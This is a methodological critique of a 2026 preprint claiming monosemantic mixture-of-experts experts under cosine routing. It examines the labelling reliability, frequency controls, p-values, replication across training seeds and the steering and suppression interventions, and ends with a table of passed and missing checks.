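In an April 2026 preprint on geometric routing, Ternovtsii and Bilak present experts that they call monosemantic by construction. They labelled the experts, tried to rule out word frequency, compared one word in two contexts and intervened on the model. They attempted most of the checks in some form, on experts simple enough to analyse one at a time.

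### How the experts work

The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts each, for a total of 8,192 experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the design more fully in a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026). They trained the models on about 14 passes through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Each expert has a read vector d and a write vector u. For a hidden state h, its output is

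SiLU(h · d) · u

where SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. An expert is therefore much like a single neuron with its own entry in the router.

The router compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers and compares their direction with one vector per expert, the expert's centroid. The expert's score is 30 times the cosine of the angle between the two. One version of the model runs the 12 highest-scoring experts. Another runs four, updates the hidden state and chooses again, for three rounds, or hops, in total.

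To label an expert, Ternovtsii and Bilak multiplied its write vector by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens. This gives a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. They then read the ten words the expert promotes most.

### One direction or one concept

The design guarantees that each expert writes in a single direction, but a single direction can promote several unrelated kinds of word. Ternovtsii and Bilak themselves judged 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, in ten categories such as time, geography and finance, and about 65% to be moderately polysemantic. If the design guaranteed monosemanticity, all 8,192 experts would be monosemantic, so "monosemantic by construction" is wrong in the ordinary sense of "monosemantic", and "restricted to one direction by construction" would be accurate.

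The forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* makes a more cautious claim about a similar model under development, whose small experts also read and write one direction each. It calls interpretability by construction a guiding vision, "not a property I've demonstrated", and lists monosemanticity among the things still to achieve.

The result is easier to reconcile with other research if monosemanticity is a matter of degree. Herbst and colleagues found cleaner neurons in models that run a smaller share of their experts, and Ternovtsii and Bilak's models run only about 1% of theirs. But Herbst and colleagues scored the best neuron for each concept, while the 15% figure covers every expert, including those that match no concept well. Ye and colleagues judged experts by their routing and found them polysemantic in all six architectures they examined.

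The labels also describe only what an expert promotes, not what activates it. In the companion paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak measured the cosine similarity between each expert's read and write vectors. It averaged 0.157, and for 62.3% of the experts it was between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that experts read one concept and write a different one. An expert labelled "temporal" might therefore respond to "in" and "since" and promote the months and years that often follow them. This would help the model predict the next word, but the expert would not be a detector of time words.

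### How reliable the labels are

The 15% figure depends on how someone read thousands of short word lists. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't report a blind rating or a second round of rating, so it's unclear how much the figure would change with a different rater. Mixing in lists from random directions would also have shown how often a rater finds a theme where there is none.

The same researchers, Ternovtsii and Bilak, used a stricter procedure on a different model in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026), which compared a cosine router with an ordinary linear one. Three language models rated 2,041 experts from 1 to 10 on how well each expert's top ten words fitted together. The raters weren't told which model an expert came from, and they scored each expert twice.

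Each rater's scores were largely consistent between the two rounds, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.93. But the three raters' average scores for the experts with cosine routing were 7.32, 6.86 and 5.95. Differences of this size matter when a study counts the experts above a cut-off. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and that an expert needs an 8 to count as a clear specialist. The rater with the highest average would then count 37% of the experts as specialists, and the rater with the lowest would count 15%, from the same lists.

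The raters classed 44% to 54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and 18% to 37% as specialists in a topic. Ternovtsii and Bilak warn that measures of monosemanticity may therefore overstate how far experts divide up text by meaning. These percentages don't apply to the April preprint, which used a different kind of expert and labelled outputs instead of the words routed to each expert.

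An example from the earlier model also shows that top words can miss some of what an expert receives. Expert 240 in the first layer had "August", "September" and "July" among its top words. In a sentence about a film released in December 1995, it received "December" with a weight of 0.74, as its top words would suggest, but it also received "positive", from "positive reviews", with a weight of 0.19.

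For the April preprint, Ternovtsii and Bilak also grouped the experts with a clustering algorithm. It found at least 20 coherent clusters, including five for different kinds of number, such as small integers and ordinal words. But it left 73.5% of the experts outside any cluster. These experts aren't necessarily polysemantic, since an expert could be unclustered because no other expert shares its clear meaning. The clusters support some of the labels, but they don't show that 15% is the right total.

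#### The same roles in a second training run

In the companion paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak tested whether experts with similar outputs appear again when training starts from a different random seed. For each expert in one model, they found the expert in the other model whose 20 most promoted words were most similar. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.15 for the version that runs 12 experts at once and 0.13 for the version with three hops. A similarity of 0.15 means the two lists share about five words.

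They describe this as about 500 times the similarity of random lists, which they put at 0.0003. However, 0.0003 is the average for one pair of random lists, and they picked the best match out of 1,024. Among 1,024 random lists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 32,000, the best match will usually share one word with the original list, for a similarity of 1/39, or 0.026. The observed similarity is five or six times that.

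This is still evidence that some roles recur. But a typical expert has no close equivalent in the second model, so an expert's label, such as "temporal", applies only to the model that contains that expert.

There seems to be no revised version of the April preprint and no published reply to it. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), which also studies the effects of intervening on routing, lists the preprint among its references, but that alone doesn't show that the preprint's results were replicated.

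### The frequency controls

Ternovtsii and Bilak also applied their frequency controls to the claim that routing distinguishes function words from content words. They divided words into function words, frequent content words and rare content words. A router that responded only to frequency would route frequent content words much like function words, while one that responded only to grammar would route them like rare content words.

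They compared the two explanations with the silhouette score, which measures how well a set of groups is separated:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each item, a is the average distance to the other members of its group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by word class gave a higher score than grouping by frequency in all eight layers. This is good evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the router responds only to frequency, because such a router should have produced the opposite result.

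It also conflicts with the abstract, which says that early layers separate tokens by frequency and deeper layers by syntactic class. The two are compatible only if the abstract means that frequency matters more in early layers than in later ones, though never as much as syntactic class. Readers who see only the abstract will get a different picture of the early layers than the results give.

#### Frequent words that are not frequent enough

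The three-way split doesn't fully match the groups for frequency. The roughly 200 function words make up 24.7% of the text, or 0.12% each on average. The 50 frequent content words make up 2.5%, or 0.05% each. The average function word is therefore still about 2.5 times as common as the average frequent content word, so a router that responded to fine differences in frequency could partly separate the two groups.

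The averages also don't show how common the most common words are. If "the" alone makes up 5% of the text, it is 100 times as common as the average frequent content word.

Repeated words could inflate the silhouette score too. Suppose the average distance is 1 between two different function words and 1.2 between a function word and a content word. If each word counts once, a function word scores (1.2 − 1)/1.2 = 0.17. Now suppose every occurrence counts, 20% of the function words in the text are "the", and two occurrences of "the" are only 0.1 apart. The average distance from "the" to its own group drops to 0.82 and its score rises to 0.32, even though the router treats function words as a class the same way in both cases. Counting each word type once therefore makes the score more convincing.

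#### Matched pairs and odds ratios

The 15 matched pairs of function and content words are a stricter control (the method comes from "Controlling for word frequency"), but they cover at most 15 of the 200 function words and probably leave out the most common ones, such as "the" and "of".

Ternovtsii and Bilak also used odds ratios to relate experts to classes of words, but an odds ratio doesn't remove the effect of frequency. The expert in the earlier example, which sorts by frequency alone, has an odds ratio of about 4.5 for function words.

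#### What the p-values can support

The abstract overstates the evidence by giving p < 0.001 for all the frequency controls. A permutation test with 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005 (see "Testing whether a category assignment is statistically reliable").

The error probably doesn't change the conclusion. Testing eight layers at an overall level of 5% requires a p-value below 0.00625 in each, and 0.005 passes. The researchers could also run more shuffles with little extra compute. It matters more whether they shuffled whole words or single occurrences.

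More importantly, these controls don't cover the labels that support the claim of monosemanticity. To test an expert labelled "temporal", Ternovtsii and Bilak would have to compare time words with other content words of the same frequency. Because they took the labels from the experts' outputs, they could also repeat the labelling with the frequency direction removed from each write vector.

### One word in two sentences

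To show that routing depends on context, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the experts selected for "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a central bank. Without a second sentence that uses "bank" in one of those same senses, the comparison can't separate the effect of the word's meaning from the effect of the surrounding words.

The comparison's three figures also contain less information than they seem to. In the fully trained version with three hops, Ternovtsii and Bilak found an overlap of 0.97 between the experts selected at successive hops, so the three figures are close to one measurement repeated three times. In a single layer, each hop selects only four experts, so the number in common can only be a whole number from 0 to 4.

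### Steering towards an expert

The preprint's best evidence comes from its interventions. In the first, Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted a token's position in the router's 64-dimensional space towards the centroid of a temporal expert. Across 44 prompts, this raised the probability of time words by a median of 321%. The companion paper's list of experiments reports a positive effect in 98% of cases, which would be 43 of the 44 prompts.

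A relative increase doesn't show how large the absolute effect was. If time words had a probability of 1% before the intervention, they would have about 4% afterwards, and the model would still usually predict something else. If they started at 20%, they would rise to 84%.

The steering test supports the label, but it is less independent evidence than it appears. Ternovtsii and Bilak called the expert temporal because its write vector gives time words high scores. Steering adds more of that vector to the hidden state, so time words should become more probable unless later layers cancel the effect. The experiment shows that later layers don't cancel it, but not when the expert runs on ordinary text or whether it has other functions. An expert that promotes both months and surnames would pass the same test for months.

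Steering can also give an expert much more influence than it normally has. The router multiplies cosines by 30 before it converts them into weights, so raising one expert's cosine by 0.1 multiplies its weight by about 20 relative to an expert whose cosine stays the same. The shift favours other experts with nearby centroids too. If several of them promote time words, the 321% increase comes from a region of the routing space rather than from one expert.

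The figure of 321% comes from one particularly responsive category and is not typical of steering, which had smaller effects in other categories. Steering towards a cluster of 36 experts for small integers raised the probability of its category by 84%, the most for any cluster that the algorithm discovered. For military and legal words, the increases were only 19% to 20%. Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that the model may spread such content over more experts.

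They repeated the interventions on a model with an ordinary linear router, raising one expert's score directly. This increased the probability of geographic words by 293%. In the same comparison, steering the cosine model towards time words increased their probability by 107%. The effect therefore doesn't require cosine routing, but the figures don't show which router is easier to steer, because the word categories differ. The 107% increase is only a third of the median from the 44 prompts, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

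### Suppressing and rewriting experts

When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked labelled experts, the probability of the matching words fell by 23.2% for geography and by 33.7% for another category. It didn't change for two others. The abstract mentions only the geography result.

Suppression confirmed the labels in only half of the categories tested. The two failures don't prove that the labels were wrong, because the router's replacement for a blocked expert may promote similar words, and other experts for the same category may already be running.

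Rewriting an expert's write vector avoids the replacement problem within that layer, because the router still selects the same expert. This halved the probability of words in the target category, so the model relies on the original vector for some predictions. But the new vector may also have contributed to the drop by promoting competing words. Making an equally large change to another active expert's write vector would show how much of the drop is specific to the labeled expert.

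#### Why a random expert is a weak control

As a control, Ternovtsii and Bilak suppressed random experts, which had no effect. This was expected because the model uses at most about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token. A random expert would run on about one token in 85, and blocking an expert that isn't running changes nothing. By contrast, the researchers expected the labelled experts to matter for the prompts. The comparison shows that blocking an active expert has more effect than blocking an inactive one.

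A matched control would be an expert in the same layer that runs at the same token, with a similar weight and an output of similar size ("Removing or steering the component" explains why). In the version that runs 12 experts at once, the 11 that run alongside the labelled expert are candidates. The researchers could block each of the 12 in turn and record which one's removal lowers the probability of geographic words the most. If the label were irrelevant, that would be the labelled expert in about one prompt in 12, or roughly four out of 44. A count of 15 or more would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

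To check the steering result, the researchers could move the token the same distance towards the centroid of an expert with a different label and measure the probability of time words again. If it also rose sharply, the disturbance itself would explain part of the effect.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) shows that the choice of control can reverse a conclusion. It compares the experts that a router chose for a token with alternatives that carry a similar load. When both the expert under test and the experts ranked before it changed, all 39 results for lower-ranked experts favoured the alternatives. When the experts ranked before it stayed the same, all 39 favoured the router's choice. Matching for load was not enough, because an expert's value also depended on which other experts were active. A control for the geographic expert should likewise leave the other active experts unchanged.

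### The results side by side

| Check | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the expert promotes the labelled words | Passed | Median increase of 321% for time words, smaller effects for other categories |
| The effect appears with another type of router | Passed | Steering also works with a linear router |
| Each expert has one meaning | Partly passed | 15% clear specialists, about 65% moderately polysemantic |
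| The same roles appear in a second training run | Partly passed | Best matches share about five of 20 words |
| Frequency doesn't explain the split between function and content words | Partly passed | Word class beats frequency in eight layers, but the larger groups differ in frequency and there are only 15 matched pairs |
| The association is stronger than chance | Partly passed | 200 shuffles support p = 0.005 at best, not 0.001 |
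| Removing the expert harms its category | Partly passed | Probability falls in two categories and stays the same in two |
| Other readers agree with the labels | Missing | No blind or repeated rating |
| Frequency doesn't explain labels such as "temporal" | Missing | The controls cover only function and content words |
| Routing depends on word sense | Missing | One word, with no baseline for the same sense |
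| The labelled expert matters more than an equally active one | Missing | Random experts rarely run |

Both clear passes concern what happens when the model uses an expert more than usual. They support the claim that some experts promote a recognisable category of words and that researchers can use this to change the output. The claim that experts in general have a single meaning would need support from the other checks, and the ratings contradict it for most experts.

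Ternovtsii and Bilak state several limits themselves. They don't claim that the results extend to other kinds of text, to experts that can write in more than one direction, or to models with billions of parameters. They consider the most important open question to be whether the findings hold in models that large with more complex experts. They tested interventions on ten categories, and on only seven of the 16 new clusters that the algorithm found, so they accept that wider testing may find experts that are less cleanly specialised or have weaker effects. They also found that effects add up across experts in different layers but not within the same layer, which limits how precisely anyone can steer several categories at once.
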